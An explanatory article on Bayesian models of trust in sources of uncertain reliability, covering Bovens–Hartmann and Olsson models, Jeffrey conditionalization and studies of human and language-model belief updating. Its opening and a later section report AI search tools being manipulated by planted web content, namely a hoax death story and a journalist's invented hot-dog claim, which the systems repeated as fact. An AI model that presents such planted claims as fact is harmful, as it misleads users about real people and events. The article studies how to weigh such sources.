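# How an AI should update on sources of unknown reliability: Bayesian models and what current systems do

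## What does it mean to update on a source of unknown reliability?

An agent that learns from others has to judge whether a claim is true and, at the same time, how far to trust its source. A *source* may be a witness, an instrument, a website or the user of a chatbot. A *report* is one statement by a source that a claim is true or false. Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief with mathematical tools, has a family of probability models for this problem. AI systems constantly face it when they read web pages.

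A case from June 2026 shows the difficulty. Members of a Reddit group invented a story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and a site called WKNA49 published it as news. DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, Search Assist, then reportedly presented the deaths as fact, citing the WKNA49 article next to an unrelated ABC News report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

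Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents that match the question and adds them to a language model's input before the model writes its answer. The model can then draw on both its training and the fetched documents. When the two conflict, something has to determine how much weight the documents get.

### When the reliability is known

Bayesian epistemology starts from degrees of belief. If a person is 80% confident that something holds, then in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* that person has a *credence* of 0.8 in it. Credences in a set of rival possibilities should be non-negative and sum to 1, and they should change with new evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

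posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence in a claim before the report, and the posterior is the credence after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A source that is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so its affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 4. An agent with a credence of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which the affirmation raises to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. An agent that starts at 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, a credence of about 0.31. If the second agent jumped to 0.8 because the source is "80% reliable", it would be wrongly ignoring its prior. On these figures, someone who gave the rabies story odds of one to a million before seeing the page should give it four to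 a million afterwards.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. On the natural-log scale, the 80% source adds about 1.39 to the log-odds when it affirms a claim and subtracts about 1.39 when it denies one, whatever the agent believed beforehand.

Some sources err more often in one direction than the other. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes a source by two numbers, as medical statisticians describe a test. The first, *p*, is the probability that the source affirms the claim if it is true, and the second, *q*, is the probability that it affirms the claim if it is false. An affirmation has the likelihood ratio *p*/*q* and a denial has (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). For several such sources, the ratios multiply. If four different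 sources each have *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, three affirmations and one denial give 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16, enough to move a credence of 0.1 to 0.64. Haenni and Hartmann also trace a related formula to Laplace. His version, for witnesses who agree, has no prior, so it matches Bayes' rule only for an agent that begins at 0.5.

Multiplying is valid only if the reports are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one report carries no information about another. This is weaker than plain independence. With a prior of 0.5 and two 80% sources, an affirmation from the first raises the probability of an affirmation from the second from 0.5 to 0.68, because it makes the claim itself more likely. Conditional independence rules out any further link, such as copying. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch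 (2020) illustrate conditional independence with climate research teams that share no apparatus and don't compare results before publishing.

A *Bayesian network* represents assumptions of this kind in a diagram. Each variable is a node, with an arrow to every variable that depends directly on it. Each node also has a table of the variable's probabilities given the variables it directly depends on. Here, an arrow runs from the claim to each report. There are no arrows between the reports because we assume they are conditionally independent given the claim.

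### When the reliability is uncertain

The agent has no hit rate for WKNA49. The natural remedy is to make reliability a variable, with its own node and an arrow to the report, and have the agent assign probabilities to its possible values. The standard models draw no arrow between reliability and the claim. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend that choice with the example of an acquaintance who posts that vaccines cause autism, where an arrow would mean that the medical facts shape the acquaintance's character, or the reverse. They allow exceptions, such as the claim that human beings suffer from confirmation bias, because its truth bears on how reliable any human source is.

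Let R be the probability that the source's report is right, the same for true and false claims, and let μ be the average of R over the values the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The agent expects the source to affirm a true claim with probability μ and a false one with probability 1 − μ. The likelihood ratio for an affirmation is therefore μ/(1 − μ), which depends on the agent's uncertainty about R only through μ. An agent certain that the source is right 80% of the time and an agent that gives equal probability to 60% and 100% should respond identically to a single report. The agent has to average the reliabilities, not the likelihood ratios. The second agent's two possible ratios are 1.5 and infinity, so averaging them would make the report conclusive.

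*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reaches the same result for a source that is either reliable or not: the reliability variable drops out and leaves "just another likelihood ratio". The paper also shows that when a page relays somebody else's findings, its error rate limits the strength of its report as evidence, so past a certain point stronger findings barely help. Suppose a laboratory result favours a claim by 99 to 1, but the page that relays it gets results right only 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the page's report is then about 3.9, and it would be only 4 if the laboratory result were conclusive. People seem to have some sense of this interaction between evidence and source. When Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short arguments, such as one for the safety of a drug, strong evidence and a reliable source together earned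 higher ratings than their separate effects would predict.

The average is no longer enough once there is a second report. A coin example shows why. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an observer who has seen one head in two tosses with one who has seen twenty in forty. Starting from a uniform prior, both predict heads with probability 0.5. After one more head, the first observer moves to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51.

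Reliability works the same way. Suppose one source makes two separate observations bearing on the same claim and affirms it both times. If σ² is the variance of the agent's credences about R, the joint likelihood ratio is

(μ² + σ²) / ((1 − μ)² + σ²)

For an agent sure the source is 80% reliable, σ² is zero and the ratio is 16. For an agent undecided between 60% and 100%, σ² is 0.04 and the ratio falls to 8.5. The ratio falls because both reports depend on the same unknown reliability. If the source is poor, both are more likely to be wrong, so the second is a weaker check on the first. In the network, the reports are conditionally independent given the claim and the reliability, but not given the claim alone.

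Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, derive the exact log-odds for a source with a visible track record, starting from a uniform prior over its reliability. When all of a source's reports affirm the claim, their formula reduces to a simple pattern. If the record shows *c* correct and *w* wrong measurements, the *k*-th affirmation multiplies the odds by (*c* + *k*)/(*w* + *k*). A source with 3 correct out of 3 and a source with 39 correct out of 48 both start with a factor of 4. The next two factors are 2.5 and 2 for the first source, 3.7 and 3.5 for the second. Starting from a credence of 0.1:

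| What the agent knows about the source | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right exactly 80% of the time | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 39 of 48 past measurements correct | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 3 past measurements correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Three unconnected sources, each with a record of 3 out of 3, would bring the agent's probability to 0.88, because their unknown reliabilities are independent. In these calculations, each report rests on a new observation. If a site prints one story three times, the formula counts the underlying observation only once.

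### Where the estimate of reliability comes from

A distribution over R describes what the agent knows about the source, not the source itself. Haenni and Hartmann stress this distinction because a source's true behaviour is often inaccessible. The agent's estimate of the source's reliability is its *trust*. For example, a website can be right 97% of the time while a newcomer's trust in it is reasonably 0.6.

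That estimate of reliability can come from outside the model. Makers of pregnancy tests can compare results with who turned out to be pregnant, and later users can rely on the resulting error rates. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based estimation. It requires outcomes known with practical certainty, which may not exist for a page about a disputed or very recent event. Alternatively, an agent can infer a source's reliability within the model from how well its report fits what the agent already believes. In their example, Anna doubts that vaccines cause autism and sees an acquaintance endorse the claim. She lowers her trust in the acquaintance and, if she had thought that person highly reliable, also raises her credence in the claim. The Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models both infer reliability this way.

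The table above mixes the two approaches. The track record comes from outside the model, but the shrinking factors reflect an inference within it about how good the source would have to be if the claim were false. Jeffrey conditionalization, a well-known rule for updating on uncertain evidence, does not allow for such an inference. The agent supplies a probability for the evidence, and the rule uses it to update the probability of the claim, but the rule does not specify how the agent should arrive at the probability it supplies.

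### Why a report can be wrong

A single reliability figure also doesn't show why a source is wrong. Madsen and colleagues separate expertise, the capacity to give accurate information on a topic, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. In their example, a carpenter who knows wood thoroughly may still praise the wrong kind to get rid of surplus stock. Merdes and colleagues cite other work that adds bias, a tendency towards one answer.

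These faults affect the likelihood ratio differently. Honest incompetence moves it towards 1 from either side. Dishonesty can push it below 1. For example, a well-informed liar who is right only 20% of the time has a ratio of 1/4, and an agent that knows this can learn as much as it would from an honest source who is right 80% of the time, by believing the opposite. Usually the agent does not know. If it thinks the source is equally likely to be that liar or that honest source, μ is 0.5 and a single report provides no evidence. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got both systems to repeat that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. This was competent dishonesty, since he was about as well placed as anyone to know whether the claim was true.

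A biased source's affirmations and denials differ in strength as evidence. A source that affirms true claims 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 when it says yes, but 1/4 when it says no. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44 percent of cases, it drew on a company blog that ranked the company itself first. Most companies would publish that ranking whether or not it was true, so it is very weak evidence, but the same blog ranking a rival first would be strong evidence. Biased sources therefore need separate values for *p* and *q*, because a single hit rate can't represent both cases.

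### What "belief" means for a language model

To compare a language model with these formulas, researchers need a number for its credence. They can ask the model to write down a probability, or they can compute one from the scores it assigns to possible next tokens, the words or word fragments from which it builds text. Huang and colleagues use the scores, subtracting the score of NO from the score of YES to get log-odds that are directly comparable with the Bayesian answer. This is a forced choice between two tokens, and it may not match what the model would write if it answered freely.

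Stated confidence and token probability often disagree. A review summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. That ranking seems to depend on the text that precedes the answer when its token probability is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held answers fixed in five open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) and changed only that text. The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated.

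Researchers can test whether different measurements of a model's belief reflect a single belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) questioned nine models about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. They used 16 differently worded requests, ranging from plain probabilities to bets and yes-or-no decisions, then checked whether a single hidden number per case could predict a model's remaining answers. It could for the most capable models, and one stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. The fit was much worse for weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose decisions changed with wording that should have made no difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break the rules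 of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue.

So a stated probability from a strong model is a usable measure of credence, provided the experimenter asks in the same way before and after the report. But it doesn't capture the spread around that probability. Li and colleagues gave nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models 64 coin tosses, either written out or summarised as counts, and measured how much new evidence it took to shift the resulting estimate. A Bayesian would give both formats the same weight. Across the models, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 observations when written out and 9 to 151 when summarised, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

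## How can one report change both belief in a claim and trust in its source?

A reader who finds an incredible story on an unfamiliar website often learns more about the website than about the story. The formulas so far use the average of the possible reliabilities to update the agent's credence in the claim, but they give little information about how the report changes its opinion of the source. To update both, the agent has to keep reliability as a variable in the network and apply Bayes' rule to the claim and the source together.

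In this network, the claim H and the source's reliability REL each have an arrow to the report REP but not to each other, so learning about one tells us nothing about the other until we know what the source reported.

A report links the truth of a claim to the reliability of its source, even if the two were independent beforehand. Suppose a friend tells an agent that it is snowing in Cairo. Either it is snowing there or the friend is a poor source, and evidence for one explanation now counts against the other. If the agent learns that the friend was guessing, snow becomes as improbable as it was before the report. If photographs confirm the snow, the agent trusts the friend more. Statisticians call this pattern *explaining away*, and it occurs whenever somebody observes the common effect of two independent causes.

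### The Bovens–Hartmann model

The simplest model of this kind comes from *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, in which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study how much a scientist can learn from an instrument that may be unreliable. In their model, a source is either reliable, which means it is always right, or a randomising source, which affirms the claim with probability *a* whether the claim is true or false. The agent has a prior credence *h* in the claim and a trust *r*, which is its credence that the source is reliable.

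Take an improbable claim, *h* = 0.1, and a source the agent moderately trusts, *r* = 0.6, with *a* = 0.5. There are four possible situations:

| Claim | Source | Credence before the report | Probability of an affirmation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| True | Randomising | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| False | Reliable | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Randomising | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

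The products sum to 0.26, the probability that the source affirms the claim at all. The claim is true in 0.08 of that, so the new credence is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. The source is reliable in 0.06 of it, so the new trust is 0.23. In symbols:

P(H | REP) = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / [*h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) + (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *r*)]

P(REL | REP) = *hr* / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

The two denominators are the same number written differently.

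A source known to be right 80% of the time would also have produced a credence of 0.31, because the agent's overall probability that this source is right is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The larger calculation also shows the fall in trust. Trust falls because the agent had put more than half its credence on a reliable source and a false claim (the third row), and the affirmation rules that combination out.

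The table also quantifies explaining away. The agent's credence in the claim goes to 1 if it later learns that the source was reliable, and returns to 0.1 if it learns that the source was guessing. The credence of 0.31 is the average of these two values, weighted by the new trust (0.23 × 1 + 0.77 × 0.1).

A reliable source affirms the claim exactly when it is true, so the agent expects a reliable source to affirm it with probability *h*. A randomising source affirms it with probability *a*. An affirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*, and trust rises only if *h* is greater than *a*. In the example, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.3. A denial would have multiplied them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*) = 1.8 and raised trust to 0.73.

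People often summarise the model by saying that improbable claims cost a source trust. With *a* at 0.5, the usual default, anything less likely than not does. But the result depends heavily on *a*. With *h* and *r* as before:

| Probability *a* that a randomising source affirms the claim | New credence in the claim | New trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
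| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Suppose a newspaper prints the winning lottery number out of a million possible ones. The prior for that number, *h*, was one in a million, but readers don't trust the newspaper any less for printing it. The model gives the same result, because a paper that printed numbers at random would also have printed this one with probability *a* of one in a million. Since *a* equals *h*, trust stays at 0.6 and credence in the number jumps to about 0.6. Suppose instead that a man says his own ticket has won, and that one unreliable ticket holder in a hundred would say so. The prior is the same, but *a* is now 0.01, so credence in his claim reaches only about 1 in 6,600 and trust in him collapses too. The agent therefore has to consider both how likely the claim is and how likely a source with no knowledge of the matter would be to make it.

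Real sources rarely answer at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption that unreliable ones do, as a minimal model for somebody who knows almost nothing about how an unreliable source produces its reports. Uncertainty about whether a source is reliable or a randomiser can then represent partial reliability. This works for a single report but becomes awkward over several, because a source that affirms a claim once and denies it once must be a randomiser, however good its other reports are.

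Sources often report evidence for a claim rather than the claim itself. A doctor may tell a patient "your blood test shows a raised marker" instead of "you have the disease". Bovens and Hartmann's original network covers this case by adding a node for a "testable consequence" between the claim and the report. Suppose the marker is raised in 75% of people with the disease and 25% of people without it, and the other numbers stay the same. A report of a raised marker then lifts the credence in the disease from 0.1 to only 0.17. Trust falls from 0.6 to 0.47, which is less than it would fall after a report of the disease itself, because a raised marker had a prior probability of 0.3 and the disease only 0.1. The agent judges a source by the probability of what the source said, which may be quite different from the probability of the conclusion the agent cares about.

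### Olsson's model

The philosopher Erik Olsson and his collaborator Staffan Angere developed a model of reliability as part of Laputa, a simulation of social networks. In their model, a source's reliability is a number *x* from 0 to 1, the probability that the source affirms the claim if it is true. A source with *x* = 1 is always right, one with *x* = 0.5 is a randomiser, and one with *x* = 0 is always wrong. Trust in the source is a probability distribution over *x*.

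Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, set out the assumptions for a single source:

- *Source Symmetry*: the source is as good at denying false claims as at affirming true ones.
- *Principal Principle*: given that the source has reliability *x*, speaks, and the claim is true, the agent's credence that it will affirm the claim is *x*.
- *Communication Independence*: whether the source speaks at all depends neither on the truth of the claim nor on the source's reliability.

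The last of these is less innocent than Vallinder and Olsson suggest, since many websites publish only when they have something startling to say. But it keeps the mathematics short. If *M* is the mean of the trust distribution, an affirmation has these effects:

new credence = *hM* / [*hM* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *M*)]

new weight on *x* = old weight on *x* × [*hx* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *x*)] / [*hM* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *M*)]

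The first line is the formula for a source of known reliability *M*. The second shifts weight towards the values of *x* that make the affirmation most probable.

Suppose the trust distribution is Beta(3,1), which has a mean of 0.75. Beta distributions are a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and this one describes an agent that started with no opinion about *x* and then saw the source get two things right and nothing wrong. With *h* = 0.1 again, the probability of an affirmation is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. After an affirmation, the credence rises from 0.1 to 0.075/0.30 = 0.25, and the mean trust falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

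The fall in trust follows from a short formula. If σ² is the variance of the trust distribution, multiplying the second line by *x* and averaging gives

new mean trust = *M* + σ²(2*h* − 1) / [*hM* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *M*)]

Here σ² is 0.0375, so the change is 0.0375 × (−0.8)/0.30 = −0.10. The sign depends only on whether *h* is above or below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the agent learns nothing about the source, because the report was equally likely under every value of *x*. Vallinder and Olsson derive the same thresholds and a matching one for the claim, in which an affirmation raises the credence only if *M* is above 0.5.

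The variance also affects how much trust changes. An agent with a Beta(30,10) distribution also has a mean trust of 0.75, and its credence in the claim also rises to 0.25, but its trust falls only to 0.74 because it has seen far more of the source. Vallinder and Olsson say that their update ignores the weight of evidence behind trust, and they recommend the model mainly for strangers online who have no track record with each other. On this arithmetic they concede too much, because a narrow distribution at least partly captures the effect of a track record.

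The two examples are closer than they look, because the Bovens–Hartmann figure of 0.23 is the credence that the source is perfect, while Olsson's 0.65 is an expected rate of correct answers. A source with a 0.23 chance of being perfect and a 0.77 chance of being a coin-tosser has an expected rate of 0.62, down from 0.80. With *a* = 0.5, the Bovens–Hartmann model is Olsson's formula applied to an agent that considers only two possible rates of correct answers, 1 and 0.5.

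They differ when *a* is not 0.5, as the lottery example shows. Under Source Symmetry, a newspaper with *M* = 0.75 that errs a quarter of the time has a one in four chance of affirming any particular false claim, including a claim about one number out of a million. The agent's credence in the printed number would rise only to three in a million, and its trust in the newspaper would drop to 0.60, which is plainly wrong. Source Symmetry suits yes-or-no questions put to the source better than cases where the source picks one statement out of many it could have made. Vallinder and Olsson treat the assumption as a convenience that a more complicated version of the model can drop.

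### How a source comes to count as a liar

Olsson's range of reliability extends below 0.5, where a source's reports are false more often than true. This can happen without anyone intending it. Merdes and colleagues mention an instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads "hot" when the temperature is low. When the agent's mean trust in a source drops below 0.5, the agent starts to treat the source's affirmation of a claim as evidence against that claim.

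An agent may think a source is more likely to be wrong than right before it speaks, as many people do about a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another. It may also come to think so from the source's reports. If the agent starts from Beta(3,1), one report is not enough, since even a claim it considers impossible lowers mean trust only to 0.60. But if the source makes three claims on unrelated subjects, each with a prior of 0.1, mean trust falls from 0.75 to 0.65, then 0.56, then 0.48. A fourth such claim would then lower the agent's credence in it from 0.10 to 0.093, even though the agent has not checked any of the claims.

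When mean trust is below 0.5, the model can also produce odd-sounding results, such as a report that raises trust in the source but lowers belief in the claim. Suppose the agent's trust has a Beta(1,3) distribution, with mean 0.25, and the source affirms a claim the agent believes to degree 0.9. By Bayes' rule, mean trust rises to 0.35 because the source said something probable, while credence in the claim falls to 0.75 because the agent expects the source to be wrong more often than right.

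Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that the agent's prior opinions can settle whether a report counts for or against a claim. The Bovens–Hartmann model avoids this problem by leaving out systematic liars, meaning sources that are always wrong. They would be easy to add as a third kind of source. But an agent that cannot recognise liars will never mistake an honest source for one, which is a practical reason to leave them out if they are rare. The drawback is that the agent can at worst treat a real liar as noise, so it never learns to believe the opposite of what the liar says.

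### Models that leave trust alone

Some older models of doubtful evidence never revise trust in the source. David Schum, who studied legal evidence, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl used a chain with fixed probabilities at each link, in which a claim influences a piece of evidence and the evidence influences a report of it. If the agent sets a source's reliability at 0.8, it uses 0.8 for the next report too, however strange the current one is. This is much less reasonable for an unknown website than for a pregnancy test, whose measured error rates should barely change after one surprising result.

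Jeffrey conditionalization, which takes a new probability for the evidence E as given, passes the change on to the claim:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not-E) × new P(not-E)

Suppose a disease has a prior of 0.1, and a marker is raised in 90% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. The prior probability that the marker is raised is 0.27. Suppose a conversation with the doctor leaves the patient 80% sure that the marker is raised, and that this figure already takes into account any judgement about the doctor. The patient's credence in the disease then rises from 0.1 to 0.27.

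Pearl's method for uncertain evidence is called *virtual evidence*. The agent enters a likelihood ratio for the evidence instead of a final probability, as *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* explains. If the doctor's remark favours a raised marker by 4 to 1, the credence in the marker rises from 0.27 to 0.60 and the credence in the disease to 0.20. In *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting the agent's earlier view and Pearl's method as improving it. The difference matters when a source is described as "80% reliable", because an agent that enters 0.8 in Jeffrey's rule as the new probability of the evidence makes the mistake described earlier of ignoring its prior.

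Another objection to Jeffrey's rule concerns later doubts. Suppose someone sees a bicycle that looks red, becomes confident that it is red, and then learns that their colour vision was impaired. Their confidence should fall. But the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that if the bicycle's colour and the state of the person's eyesight were independent beforehand, updating on the colour alone leaves them independent, so learning about the eyesight doesn't lower the confidence. Miller replies that conditionalization is only one part of a Bayesian account of perception, and that the other part can create the missing dependence. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities.

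As the network with REL shows, a better set is the four combinations of claim and source in the first table above. If the agent spreads its new credences over all four, they capture the dependence between the claim and the source's reliability, and learning that the source was guessing returns the credence in the claim from 0.31 to 0.1. Jeffrey's rule can carry out that update, but it can't supply the four new credences, which the Bovens–Hartmann model calculates.

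### Is it circular to judge a source by one's own opinion?

Under both models, an agent should trust a source less because the source disagreed with it. This seems to risk dogmatism, since the agent dismisses the report because it doubts the claim, then keeps doubting the claim because it dismissed the report.

Vallinder and Olsson defend their model against the charge of confirmation bias by pointing to its symmetry. Expected reports raise the agent's confidence in both the claim and a trusted source, unexpected reports lower both, and nothing in the model makes the agent seek out agreeable evidence. This defence is rather weak because it concerns only the directions of change. A biased agent could change its confidence in the same directions but by the wrong amounts.

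In the first example, the affirmation's likelihood ratio of 4 depended only on *r* and *a*, so it would have been the same for an agent that thought the claim probable. The agent updates its trust and its credence together, each from its old value. Its doubt about the claim therefore enters the new credence only once, as the prior, and the fall in trust doesn't affect that calculation.

The reasoning becomes circular if the agent revises its trust first and then uses the new figure to weigh the same report. Suppose it lowers its trust to 0.23 because the claim is improbable. The report's likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1.6, and the agent's credence in the claim reaches 0.15 instead of 0.31. If the prior had been 0.9, the agent would have raised its trust to 0.73 and given the report a ratio of 6.4. The agent therefore overrates reports that agree with what it already believed and underrates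 those that don't, which is confirmation bias. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. In their theory, it makes first impressions of an expert persist and makes the order in which people meet experts matter, even when those people start with the same priors and receive the same information.

Two readers who update correctly on the same report can come to disagree about how much to trust its source. Suppose both start with a trust of 0.6 in the source, but one gives the claim a credence of 0.9 and the other 0.1. After the source affirms the claim, their credences are 0.97 and 0.31, so they are closer together about the claim, but their trust in the source is now 0.73 and 0.23.

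Two rational readers can also move in opposite directions about the claim itself, though many psychologists have taken such a split as proof of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that whether this can happen depends on the structure of the Bayesian network. If the unobserved root variables (those with no arrows into them) affect the data only through the hypothesis, two people who agree on how the variables are related must move the same way. If another factor, such as the source's reliability, also affects the data and they hold different opinions about it, they can move in opposite directions. In Olsson's model, two readers who are undecided about a claim but have mean trusts of 0.75 and 0.25 will end up at exactly those credences in the claim after one affirmation. The Bovens–Hartmann model has the same arrows but can't produce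 the split, because its worst source is uninformative rather than misleading.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Suppose each participant believed that researchers tend to find what they already think, and that most researchers disagreed with the participant. A supporter would then discount the study against deterrence, since such researchers would tend to report that result anyway, and give more weight to the study that found deterrence, since its researchers probably expected the opposite. Opponents could reason the same way in reverse. Both groups' responses could therefore be rational, though it is hard to know whether the participants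 reasoned this way.

An agent with bad priors can still misjudge its sources. If its figures for *h* and *r* match the real frequencies, then 23% of the sources that affirm such claims will be reliable, as it expects. But if claims to which it gives a credence of 0.1 are in fact true half the time, then 60% of the sources that affirm them are reliable, and the agent still estimates 23%. It distrusts good sources because they know something it doesn't. Bayes' rule makes the agent's trust consistent with its other opinions, so that trust is accurate only if those opinions are good. Simulations can test whether this kind of inference helps an agent over a series of reports.

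### Whether people revise trust in this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in its source. They wrote short scenarios that paired an expected or unexpected claim with a reliable or unreliable source. For example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict said that one of the best remedies for a severe cough was either plenty to drink or valium. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations, across several topics.

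In one pair of experiments, participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after they learned who had made it. In another pair, different participants rated the source's reliability before and after they learned what it had said. The first experiment of each pair recruited mainly through e-mail lists at Lund University, and the second used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The brackets hold 95% credible intervals:

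| What participants rated | Condition | Change, Lund sample | Change, Mechanical Turk sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim (99 and 79 people) | Reliable source | +1.84 [1.37, 2.30] | +2.23 [1.76, 2.70] |
| The claim (99 and 79 people) | Unreliable source | −0.72 [−1.15, −0.29] | −1.73 [−2.28, −1.18] |
| The source (131 and 79 people) | Expected claim | +0.45 [0.18, 0.74] | +0.51 [0.20, 0.83] |
| The source (131 and 79 people) | Unexpected claim | −1.12 [−1.43, −0.80] | −0.20 [−0.64, 0.22] |

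Three of the four effects appeared in both samples. The fourth, a loss of trust after an unexpected claim, was clear in the Lund sample but inconclusive in the Mechanical Turk sample, probably because the claims surprised the Mechanical Turk participants less. When participants in the claim-rating experiments first saw the unexpected claims, their average rating was 2.96 in the Lund sample and 4.31 in the Mechanical Turk sample, the latter not far below the middle of the scale. Both models predict a smaller loss of trust when a claim is close to the threshold.

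The most striking result is that belief in a claim fell after an unreliable source asserted it, which the Bovens–Hartmann model doesn't allow. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model, in which a source can be more likely to be wrong than right. But *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference report on the Lund experiments, lists very different unreliable sources, including an oven salesperson on commission, who has a motive to mislead, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who has none. An average across such different cases can't show whether people thought a source was more likely to be wrong than right. Someone who hears only a drug addict recommend a remedy may also conclude that nobody better was willing to recommend it, which would lower their belief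 even if they didn't suspect a lie. And participants rated how "convincing" a claim was, so their ratings after the source appeared may partly be ratings of the source's argument.

The last experiment did not ask participants about reliability. On Mechanical Turk, 416 people read that a source had told somebody something expected or unexpected and had later made a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. A control group saw only the neutral claim. Participants rated only this claim, which was the same in every condition. They rated it 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.05. So people had apparently judged the source by its first claim and applied that judgement to the next.

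Most of that gap seems to come from lost trust. The neutral claim scored 0.56 points lower after an unexpected statement than in the control group, and only 0.09 points higher after an expected one. However, neither comparison with the control group was decisive by the researchers' own criterion. Because the ratings are not probabilities, the experiments can show that people move in the directions the models predict, but not whether they move by the right amounts. An agent that pre-screened its sources would have produced the same pattern.

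## How can an agent learn a source's reliability without knowing the truth?

A new website or a witness to a single crime often has no track record. An agent can still judge the source's reports against what it already believes, as in the examples so far, or it can compare many sources across many claims to see which ones agree with each other.

### Checking reports against outcomes

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that outcome-based learning, which counts how many of a source's past reports were right, needs events that recur and that somebody can observe. A court hears a witness on one case, and the Kennedy assassination happened only once, so neither provides a track record to count. An agent may still have indirect evidence, such as a speech pattern that past studies have linked to lying, but those studies also needed known outcomes.

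An agent's estimate of a source's reliability doesn't have to be very accurate. If the agent treats a source that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 66% of the time, it will still approach the truth as independent reports accumulate, only more slowly. The serious mistake is to count a source's affirmations as evidence for a claim when they are evidence against it.

Checking a source against outcomes also raises a philosophical worry, because outcomes have to be observed too. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, note that nobody directly observes even a pregnancy, only a growing belly or, later, a baby. If every check relies on another observation that could be wrong, no check rests on anything certain. They still treat outcomes as a separate category, for the practical reason that some outcomes are far more certain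 than the reports they test. A more ordinary problem is that a source's record only carries over to similar claims, so a site's accuracy on football scores is a poor guide to the quality of its medical advice.

### Judging reports by present beliefs

The Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models describe belief-based learning, in which a report that fits the agent's beliefs raises its trust in the source and a report that doesn't fit lowers it. Once a source has made several reports, there are two ways to do the calculation, and they give different answers.

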